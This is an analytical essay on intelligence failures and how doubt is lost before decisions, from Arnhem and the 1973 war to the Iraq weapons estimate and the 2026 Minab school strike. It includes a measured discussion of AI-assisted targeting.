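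The first doubt was reasonable for a day or two, and the divisions did have few tanks, but that did not mean they could not fight. They still had experienced soldiers, armoured cars, half-tracks and plenty of ammunition, and they had trained specifically to fight airborne landings. Montgomery later admitted that he had known they were there, but that "we were wrong in supposing" they could not fight effectively.

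Others saw the danger beforehand. General Miles Dempsey, whose Second Army had to reach the bridges by road, wrote in his diary that the Germans seemed determined to hold the area. He proposed crossing the Rhine at Wesel, further south. General Walter Bedell Smith, the chief of staff at Allied headquarters, later suggested landing a second division at Arnhem, taken from the American landings if necessary. Smith recalled that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

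Each option had a drawback. Crossing at Wesel would have meant giving up Arnhem, which the British chiefs of staff wanted as a way to cut supplies to the sites launching V-2 missiles at London. Moving a division north would have left fewer troops to take the southern bridges, which the tanks needed to reach Arnhem. Delay might have given the Germans time to recover. Montgomery also had a less defensible reason to hurry, which was that he wanted to get into Germany before the Americans.

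He did make one substantial hedge. After talking to Dempsey, he enlarged the force from one airborne division to three, and the British division took anti-tank guns. These changes would have worked well against a modest number of tanks. But the operation still depended on crossing three major rivers in sequence and on a relief force advancing along a single raised road. If each crossing had an independent 80% chance of success (an invented figure), all three would succeed only about half the time. The plan had no good alternative if the road was blocked, and lightly armed troops north of the Rhine could not easily withdraw.

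The landings were also spread over three days. RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden* explains that there was too little daylight to fly twice on the first day, and that tired crews would make mistakes. The ground around the bridge was full of ditches and unsuitable for large glider landings, so most troops had to land some distance away. Each of these choices was defensible on its own, but together they depended on the Germans reacting slowly, an assumption the planners should have questioned in light of the warnings.

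Allied troops landed on September 17. On the second day, fog in England delayed the next airlift by five hours, and German guns again halted the tanks on the road, according to the RAF Museum. The Germans assembled trainees, convalescents, sailors and retreating infantry around the core of the 9th SS far faster than anyone expected, and they effectively destroyed the British 1st Airborne Division.

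Major Brian Urquhart, the intelligence head of the British Airborne Corps, told the author Cornelius Ryan that shortly before the Arnhem operation he had shown his commander, General Frederick Browning, low-level photographs of German tanks near the city. Browning was uninterested, and Urquhart was soon sent on sick leave. Ryan's *A Bridge Too Far* (1974) and the film made the story famous, but for decades nobody could find the photographs.

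A photograph found in a Dutch university's collection in 2014 shows tanks under trees a few miles north of Arnhem. It was taken from a Spitfire at high altitude on September 12. Ritchie thinks it is almost certainly the source of Urquhart's picture, enlarged until it looked like a low-level one. But the tanks were old models with short guns, which the SS divisions are not known to have used at Arnhem. They probably belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Goering Division that had used the area for years. Another photograph shows that the tanks had left by late afternoon. They probably went south, where Allied aircraft and American paratroopers met tanks from that regiment on September 17.

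Old tanks were about as likely to be at a known tank training ground whether or not the SS had arrived, so the photograph should barely have changed the estimate. Ritchie also shows that Browning did not hide the threat, since he told senior officers about the SS corps on September 7. Some of this remains inference, because few of the interpreters' wartime reports survive and nobody has found one that identifies these tanks. But hardly any German tanks were in the Arnhem area when the British landed, and most of those that fought there arrived from September 19 onwards. An intelligence officer who persuaded Browning to worry only about the tanks in the photograph would have drawn his attention to the wrong danger.

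### Israel, 1973

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence directorate believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft and missiles that could suppress the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this belief "the Concept". It was based on excellent sources, including Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was passing documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

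The Concept had accurately described earlier Egyptian thinking. But in October 1972, President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land covered by anti-aircraft missiles, and Egypt would pursue its remaining aims through diplomacy. This plan did not require Egypt to defeat Israel's air force everywhere. The analysts had inferred Sadat's intentions from his capabilities, which was valid only if he wanted the kind of war they imagined.

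Evidence against the Concept accumulated in the autumn. On September 25 King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Egypt moved large forces to the canal under cover of an exercise. At the start of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might conceal preparations for war. On October 4 and 5 the Soviet Union hurriedly evacuated its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria, and aerial photographs showed an exceptional concentration of forces along the canal.

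General Eli Zeira, who headed the directorate, still judged war unlikely. On October 5 his analysts listed many of the signs of an attack but concluded that the probability was low because Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed. They treated the Concept as fact when interpreting these signs, even though the signs gave them reason to doubt it.

A similar alarm in the spring made this easier. In April and May 1973, Marwan and others warned of war. Zeira called it unlikely, but the chief of staff, General David Elazar, put the army on a higher state of readiness, known as Blue-White, for several months. Commonly quoted figures for the cost start at about $10 million. No attack came, which made Zeira look right and Elazar wasteful, though it was weak evidence about either man's judgement. Sadat later described the spring alarm as part of his deception, while some historians think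 he had postponed a real attack.

Israel relied on reservists for most of its army, so its main choice in October was whether to call them up. A full mobilisation would interrupt the economy, and Meir's ministers worried that Egypt or Syria might take it as preparation for an Israeli attack. But being caught without the reserves could do far more harm. If a surprise attack would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation, and mobilising would prevent that harm, then mobilising is justified once the chance of attack exceeds 1%. The ministers could therefore justify calling up at least some reservists without thinking war was likely, as long as they thought the chance was more than tiny.

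The government hedged in the north by reinforcing the Golan Heights, which Syrian tanks could cross quickly to reach Israeli villages. The reinforcements brought the Israeli force there to about 177 tanks, against some 1,400 Syrian ones. On October 5 Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert, but he did not ask to mobilize the reserves because he assumed military intelligence would give him a day or two's notice. Only about 450 soldiers held the line of small forts along the canal.

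Before dawn on October 6, the Mossad's director reported from London that Marwan now expected war that day. Elazar asked for full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a smaller call-up. Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused to strike first because she feared losing American support. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, some four hours earlier than Marwan had predicted.

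Egypt crossed the canal and Syria overran much of the southern Golan. Israel recovered within days and ended the war with some troops across the canal and others within artillery range of the outskirts of Damascus, but about 2,600 Israeli soldiers had died. Elazar's reinforcement of the Golan probably did much to prevent a worse defeat.

The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, published its first findings in April 1974. It blamed the analysts' stubborn adherence to the Concept and Zeira's promise to give enough warning for an orderly mobilisation. It found no grounds for such an absolute promise and faulted the army for basing its defence plans on it. It recommended removing Zeira, three other intelligence officers and Elazar. It also proposed strengthening research outside military intelligence, so that ministers could compare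 more than one national estimate.

The commission cleared Meir and Dayan of direct responsibility, which angered many Israelis, and Meir resigned within days. Historians still argue about who was to blame. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph largely blames Zeira, arguing that he failed to activate special listening devices in Egypt but let his superiors think they were working and had detected nothing. Elazar may therefore have mistaken the lack of collection for a lack of evidence. Zeira disputed this account and argued that Marwan was a double agent, a claim that Bar-Joseph and the Mossad reject. Yigal Kipnis, another Israeli historian, places more of the blame on the political leaders, who had shown little interest in Sadat's peace proposals earlier that year.

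### Ukraine, 2022

In October 2021 American intelligence officials told President Joe Biden that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Satellite images showed the troops, and secret sources revealed part of the plans. By early December the US government was saying publicly that Russia might attack with as many as 175,000 soldiers. Britain agreed with the assessment and in January accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly government in Kyiv. On February 18 Biden said he was convinced that President Vladimir Putin had decided to invade.

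French and German officials saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. Many remembered the mistaken American case about Iraq's weapons. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his analysts had thought an invasion would hurt Russia so much that it would choose another option. Germany's intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

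Ukraine's leaders disagreed. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, warned in November 2021 of a large attack early in the new year. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly complained in January that foreign warnings were spreading panic. Russia had massed troops in the spring of 2021 and then partly withdrawn them, so the new buildup could plausibly have been another attempt to apply pressure. Many Ukrainian officials also thought the Russian force was too small to occupy the country. They were right about this, as the French were right about the cost, but both groups wrongly assumed that Putin would recognize it too.

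Ukraine's choice was harder than Israel's because Israel could have mobilised for a few days, while Ukraine faced months of warning with an uncertain date. Zelensky said afterwards that an early public alarm would have cost the economy about $7 billion a month, as people and money left. He also feared that panic would make the country easier to conquer. Given that cost, waiting to declare a general mobilisation was at least defensible.

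The government did take limited precautions. The army moved some units, aircraft and air defences away from their bases shortly before the attack. Kyiv began calling up reservists on February 22 and declared a state of emergency the next day, but general mobilisation came only after the invasion started on February 24. The army expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region. As a result, Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian ones by about twelve to one north of Kyiv, according to a 2022 study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for RUSI, a British defence research institute. In the south, Russian forces advanced quickly from Crimea across bridges that the defenders had failed to destroy.

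The United States and Britain also hedged. They prepared sanctions and reinforced NATO's eastern members. They also published unusually detailed intelligence, partly to make it harder for Russia to invent an excuse for war. Britain sent about 2,000 light anti-tank missiles in January. These were useful whether Ukraine fought as an army or as scattered resistance groups, so the decision to send them did not depend much on how long anyone expected Kyiv to hold.

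The agencies that correctly predicted the invasion were badly wrong about what would follow. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that it could happen within 72 hours. Ukrainian troops held the capital, and by early April Russia had withdrawn from the area around it. In the south, however, Russia took the city of Kherson in about a week. General Scott Berrier, then the director of DIA, told senators in March that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment on my part".

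Scholars disagree about how bad a mistake it was. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in a 2024 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, argue that many experts counted Russian weapons and reforms but paid too little attention to Ukraine's strength and Russia's weaknesses. The RUSI study makes Kyiv's survival look less inevitable. Russia's main effort near Kyiv had come as a surprise, and a firmer hold on the airfield at Hostomel, outside the city, might have changed the first week. Kyiv's survival shows that nobody should have planned as if its fall were certain, but not that the chance of its falling was small.

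### Comparing the decisions without their results

Nimitz's decision at Midway was better than Montgomery's at Arnhem, and it would still have been better if both results had been reversed. If the 33 dive-bombers at Midway had kept flying in the wrong direction and Nimitz had lost two carriers, people might now cite the battle as a warning against trusting codebreakers. Yet he would still have tested the main claim, assigned someone to argue against it, and told his admirals when to refuse battle. If the fog had lifted over England and the tanks had reached Arnhem in time, Montgomery would have looked bold, but his plan would still have had no good answer to a quick German response.

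Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the American force in the Aleutians, received reports from the same codebreakers as Nimitz, giving the Japanese forces, a timetable and the likely targets. Theobald thought it was a ruse to draw him westward and kept his main force about 400 miles south of Kodiak, far from where the Japanese struck. His suspicion was reasonable, since that same week two American ships were broadcasting fake messages in the Coral Sea to imitate a carrier force, and the Japanese believed them. But Theobald planned as though the ruse were established, when the chance of deception was a reason to look for evidence that would distinguish a ruse from a real attack, as the water message had done for AF.

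The burden a hedge imposes matters as much as whether a leader made one. Zelensky had a serious argument against months of general mobilisation, but it does not apply to preparing the Crimean bridges for demolition, which could have been done quietly and with few resources. Elazar had even less reason to wait, because a partial call-up for one week was a small burden compared with a surprise attack. Leaders in both countries debated the burdensome precaution and gave less attention to several lighter ones.

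Like DIA's report on the Iranian sites, these warnings combined judgements of very different quality. At Arnhem and in Ukraine, they paired good evidence about where the enemy was or what it planned with a much weaker judgement about how well one side would fight. In 1973, Israel could see Egypt's forces clearly but was wrong about what Sadat wanted to do with them. Separate ratings, like those Hayden gave Bush on al-Kibar, would have shown Elazar that his confidence in the troop counts gave him no reason to trust the forecast.

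## How doubts are lost before the decision

Even if analysts carefully rate their confidence in every judgement, the ratings may never reach the person who decides. Staff officers shorten an assessment, briefers retell it, and other analysts quote it months later. Each has a sensible reason to save words, and the words expressing doubt are usually the easiest to cut.

### How a caveat disappears

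The assessment of the forest said that the rockets had probably not moved, although the chance had doubled in a month, and that confidence was low because everything depended on one nine-day-old sighting. Here is how it might travel:

| Where it goes | What the next reader or listener gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | "The chance of rockets in the forest has doubled." | The probability and the confidence level |
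| Morning briefing | "We're seeing signs of rockets in the forest." | The fact that there is one source |
| Next month's assessment | "New tracks are consistent with last month's reported deployment." | The fact that nobody had established a deployment |
| Target database | "Forest: rocket battalion." | The date of the sighting and any sign of doubt |

Nobody in this chain has to lie. The summary is even accurate, since the chance did double.

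Much of the doubt is lost in oral briefing, because people remember the briefer's tone rather than the written text, and a leader who asks "So are they there?" wants a short answer. The loss is harder to notice when a briefing feeds into a new assessment. An analyst who finds "reported deployment" in the files may count it as evidence alongside the new tracks, although it is only an earlier opinion about the same tarpaulins. As with the copied newspaper story, this double counting can raise an estimate from 43% to 69% with no new information. Doubt is also lost when analysts base one judgement on another. Three judgements that each have a 75% chance of being right, given that the ones before them are right, have only a 42% chance of all being right, but a writer who treats each as settled before starting the next will report the last one as "likely".

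A dissenting agency can put its objection in a footnote or an annex, but this helps only readers who get that far. A database entry doesn't expire on its own, so someone has to go back and recheck the intelligence behind it. That work is dull, and often nobody is assigned to do it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence Council often takes months to write an estimate, but it finished this one in about three weeks, on October 1.

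The October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stockpiles. It concluded that in 1991 Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme and Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons.

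The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq listed confidence levels but did not define them. The analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether in desperation he would share them with al-Qaeda. The case for a preventive war depended heavily on those last questions, but the public argument was mostly about whether the weapons existed, on which the analysts sounded sure.

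#### Curveball

Much of the confidence about biological weapons came from one man. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told the BND he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made germ weapons while evading inspectors. The Germans passed his account to DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

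The BND did not let the CIA question Curveball. Only one American official, a Defense Department employee, had met him before the war, and he worried that Curveball had a hangover and might be an alcoholic. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. Analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception, which meant that no observation could have counted against him.

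The estimate cited other sources for the mobile laboratories, but the Silberman-Robb Commission, a panel that President Bush appointed to investigate, found in 2005 that the biological judgement rested almost entirely on Curveball. DIA had already labelled one of the other sources a fabricator in May 2002. It issued a warning notice but never withdrew his report, so analysts found it without the warning and used it.

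On February 4, 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell was to present the case to the United Nations, the official who had met Curveball objected to using him. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a CIA officer replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The head of the CIA's European division said he had also warned the agency's leaders, but they remembered it differently. Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters cutting weak claims from his speech, but he still told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the trucks. CIA officers did not question Curveball until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports within about two months. In 2011, he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made up the story.

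#### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement relied on Iraq's attempt in 2001 to buy some 60,000 tubes of very strong aluminium. A CIA analyst thought they were for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to that and well suited to artillery rockets, since Iraq had used tubes of the same alloy and the same 81-millimetre width in rockets before. The US Army's specialists then said, wrongly, that rockets were an unlikely use, and the commission severely criticised them for this. If Iraq would have ordered the same tubes for rockets anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the order is almost no evidence of centrifuges.

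Most agencies sided with the CIA. A majority vote among agencies is a poor way to settle an engineering question, because few of them employ anyone who has built a centrifuge. The Energy Department had such people, but its view of the tubes counted as one vote. Based on other evidence, it still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme.

#### Where the dissent went

The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and rejected the nuclear judgement as a whole, writing that the activities agencies had detected did not add up to "a compelling case". Its dissent appeared at the end of the key judgements, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the Senate committee found that an editing accident had placed this opinion about 60 pages away from the passage it disputed. Bush used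 the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

Three days after the classified estimate, the agencies published an unclassified paper on the same subject. Its editors did not name the agencies that disagreed, and they removed phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read as facts. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read the classified version beyond its summary, although every senator had access to it.

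The commission found that the short daily intelligence items sent to Bush and other senior officials were "more alarmist and less nuanced" than the estimate. Their steady repetition also made it seem that there were many sources when there were few.

#### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It said analysts were "layering" new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. The commission said the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

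Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, led a review for the agency and found that after UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, analysts had little new information and relied on what they already believed. He also noted that policymakers had welcomed the technical analysis of weapons, which was wrong, but paid little attention to the largely correct analysis of what Iraqi politics and society would be like after an invasion.

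In Britain, an inquiry under Lord Butler examined the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002. It found that Britain's intelligence committee had warned ministers that the evidence was thin, but that the dossier did not make these warnings clear enough, so readers were likely to think the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was. The dossier also repeated a report that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this was thought to mean battlefield munitions, not long-range missiles.

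### Political pressure or analytic error

Neither the Senate committee nor the commission found evidence that officials had made analysts change their judgements about weapons, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues that error explains most of the failure. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq had such weapons. American analysts resisted heavy pressure to find a close working relationship between Saddam and al-Qaeda, so presumably they could have resisted pressure over weapons too. The belief in mobile laboratories took hold in 2000, under President Clinton.

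The agreement among foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks. The Germans believed in mobile laboratories, to the extent that they did, because of their source Curveball, so their belief was not an independent check on his claims.

There is also considerable evidence of political pressure on analysts. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Paul Pillar, who oversaw Middle East analysis at the National Intelligence Council, wrote in 2006 that the administration had decided on war first and used intelligence to justify it. The minutes of a British meeting in July 2002 record the head of British intelligence reporting from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The inquiries asked analysts whether anyone had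 made them change a judgement, which would uncover threats but not identify analysts who had stopped raising objections because nobody seemed to want them. Although the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, it concluded that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism".

The timing helps to separate the two explanations. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding stockpiles. By March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. This was a rare case in which the value of new information was high and the information arrived, but the council issued no new estimate before the invasion. Error can explain the belief in October, but the lack of interest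 in rechecking it by March is much harder to explain without the policy. The CIA officer's reply about Curveball supports this. In 2008 a further Senate report found that officials' statements about Iraq's nuclear programme had generally matched the estimates but left out the disagreements.

### A soil sample in Khartoum

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit a training camp complex in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the nerve agent VX.

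The main physical evidence was one soil sample, which a single agent working for the CIA had collected just outside the plant. A laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in making VX. Chemists later suggested that a pesticide residue might give a similar result, and that a trace found outside the fence did not show what happened inside. Some officials had not known that the plant made ordinary medicines, or that it had changed owners that spring.

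James Risen of the *New York Times* reported in 1999 that, before the missile strike, CIA analysts had suggested collecting more soil and State Department analysts had thought the link to bin Laden was weak. After the strike, the State Department analysts wanted to write up their doubts, but their superiors told them to drop it.

A second sample would have helped a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other intelligence gave a 10% chance that the plant was making the chemical, and that a test outside such a plant would come back positive 80% of the time, against 8% at an innocent one. One positive test would raise the probability to 53%. A second sample, taken by a different person and tested elsewhere, would then raise it to 92% if positive or lower it to 19% if negative. The plant could not be moved, so waiting a few weeks would hardly have risked losing the target. The argument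 for haste, which Clinton's advisers took seriously, was that a chemical attack might come first.

Clinton and his senior advisers told the 9/11 Commission years later that they still thought they had been right. The commission noted that "no independent evidence has emerged" to support the CIA's assessment. A chemist hired by the owner's lawyers tested samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA. In 1999 the US government released the owner's frozen assets rather than defend the freeze in court. None of this proves that the CIA's assessment was wrong, but it leaves the soil sample as nearly all the evidence for it.

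### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five precision bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured at least 20 other people. The bombs landed where the planners intended. In July, CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress how the planners had chosen that spot.

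The CIA wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had its street address but no map that marked the building, so he estimated its location from the numbering of known addresses on parallel streets. Soldiers use a version of this technique to find their approximate position in open country. In a city it can identify the right neighbourhood, but it is not accurate enough for bombing. The arms agency's headquarters was about 300 metres from the location he estimated.

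Reviewers at several headquarters then checked the target, but they all used databases that still listed the embassy at its old address across the river, which it had left in 1996. The reviews were therefore not independent, and because none of them could have found the mistake, they only added confidence. Nobody had asked the American diplomats who had visited the new building.

One CIA officer thought the building was not the arms agency, though he did not know it was the embassy. In the days before the strike he raised his doubts with colleagues and with the military staff in Italy, but got no satisfactory answer. On the night of the strike he learned that the target was still on the list and called again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The CIA later dismissed the officer who had located the building, reprimanded six others and commended the one who had objected. China has never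 accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Two European newspapers reported in October 1999 that it was deliberate, and the US government denied this.

The officer's doubt was correct and came early enough to prevent the strike. He could telephone people, but no rule required any of them to stop the strike while they checked whether he was right.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

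The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, but it had stopped looking like one a decade earlier. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

#### What press accounts say went wrong

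WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* describes preliminary American findings that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used target coordinates from old DIA data. Accounts of the warnings fall into two groups that point to different faults.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and wrote a note. According to The Decoder, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, investigators found that the people building the target list never saw this warning because the computer systems did not share data.

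Other warnings did reach people. The Pentagon's software for preparing targets alerts users to recheck old information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Unlike the analyst's note, an alert could not have identified the school, but it could have prompted someone to check the site, and one recent photograph would probably have shown the school.

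If these accounts are right, the rush is hard to excuse. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) says the school was on preselected target lists. If so, staffs had time to check it before the war, whose start date the United States and Israel chose.

#### Whether AI was to blame

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as the Defense Department's flagship AI-enabled platform. It combines many streams of data, and Palantir is its main software integrator. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude, which was part of the system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

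Some press reports, citing US officials, list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people instead, and adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it. *Outlook India* reported in September 2026 that Palantir had said there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to *The Next Web*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

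No public evidence shows that software selected the school or mistook it for a base. People had labelled it as a base years before, and any system that relied on the database would have repeated the label. AI may still have contributed by raising the number of targets beyond what the reviewers could check. With a thousand targets, a database that is 99% correct would still lead to strikes on ten wrong places. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. He thinks having someone check the decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it.

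#### Whether there is an official finding

By November 26, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had published no findings. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon received the results of an investigation separate from Central Command in April. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

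CNN also reports that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence. Its sources say this review could have gone ahead alongside the investigation. A US official told CNN that it could not, that the investigation replaced it, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed more study.

In September, experts working for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The conclusion that the building was targeted fits the account of outdated intelligence, since planners can hit the building they chose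 and still be wrong about what it is.

Caveats were also lost after the strike. President Trump first blamed Iran on the basis of unverified intelligence, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. A person quoted in the article advises briefers to tell a president when they don't know, because of "how hard it is to go back later to correct the record".

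### Pressures on analysts now

The removal of DIA's director after the leaked Iran assessment was one of several such moves in 2025. In April the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted a legal argument the administration was using for deportations. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. In August she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Both times, her office said it was ending the political use of intelligence, while critics said it was punishing unwelcome conclusions.

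An analyst who expects trouble over an assessment can choose a vaguer word or leave out a dissent without reporting anything false. Nobody outside the agencies can measure how much this changes what analysts write, so a planner in 2026 should be a little slower to treat the absence of dissent as agreement.

Restrictions on sharing can also hide doubts. CNN's sources say that Central Command "locked down" what it had learned from interviews about Minab and let only a handful of officers see it, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. There are good reasons to protect an investigation, but Central Command could have warned every targeting cell within a week, without identifying any witness, that entries in the target database might be ten years out of date.

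Software adds its own pressure, as Edmondson argued about digital platforms in general. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and that very little time is left to review each target. If a system counts targets per hour, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes finding out that a base is now a school looks less productive than one who works faster. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* rightly argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, but they also need enough time to question it.

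### Whether the remedies work

Devil's advocates have the most research behind them. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, small groups of business students worked on a strategy problem. Groups that used a devil's advocate or a structured debate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. But people can discount a colleague they know is acting, and Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate.

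The historical record is similarly mixed. The second team on al-Kibar was useful because it had expert members, a week to work and a real chance of winning the argument. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, and the unit's head reportedly warned several times in September 2023 that a conflict with Hamas might be coming, but the October 7 attack still surprised the army. On Iraq in 2002, the agencies did not need to appoint a dissenter because the centrifuge engineers already sincerely disagreed. A planner should look for a real dissenter first and assign someone to play the role only if there is none.

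The case for rechecking sources is stronger, though it rests on examples rather than experiments. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in person, they quickly discredited his story. Before the war, they lacked access to him, but a service that cannot question its source can at least say so in the first line of every report. Withdrawals need to work like product recalls. DIA's notice about the fabricator failed because it did not reach the people using his report. A database that links each assessment to its sources could send the warning automatically.

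Making dissent visible takes little effort, and officials seem to respond to it. But a bare note that "one agency disagrees" can do harm if readers react like the National War College participants, who wanted to wait even when waiting would not help. The State Department's dissent in 2002 was visible to anyone who read the key judgements to the end, but most of the people voting apparently didn't. It would help more to put the dissent beside the sentence it disputes, along with its reason and the dissenting agency's expertise, because a note such as "The government's centrifuge engineers think these tubes are for rockets" is difficult to skip.

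The remedy that best fits Belgrade and Minab is to require a named person to confirm that the data are current before a strike. No study has tested this in targeting. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, and it suggests that the result depends on how the check is carried out. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a safety checklist. When the Canadian province of Ontario later made checklists standard in its hospitals, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths. Some staff had probably learned to tick the boxes without doing the checks. Automatic alerts do even worse if people can dismiss them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. According to CNN, commanders dismissed warnings in much the same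 way before Minab.

Besides signing, the person confirming a target would therefore have to record the date of the newest image and what it shows, and would need the power to hold a strike that has no recent image. They should also use a source other than the database that produced the target, since the reviewers in 1999 all signed off on the same wrong address. The workload is manageable. If comparing old and new pictures takes half an hour per site, 50 analysts working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in a day. Targets that appear during a battle would get a quicker check or none, and a commander could still accept that risk for a missile launcher that is about to fire. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can be delayed until there is a recent photograph.
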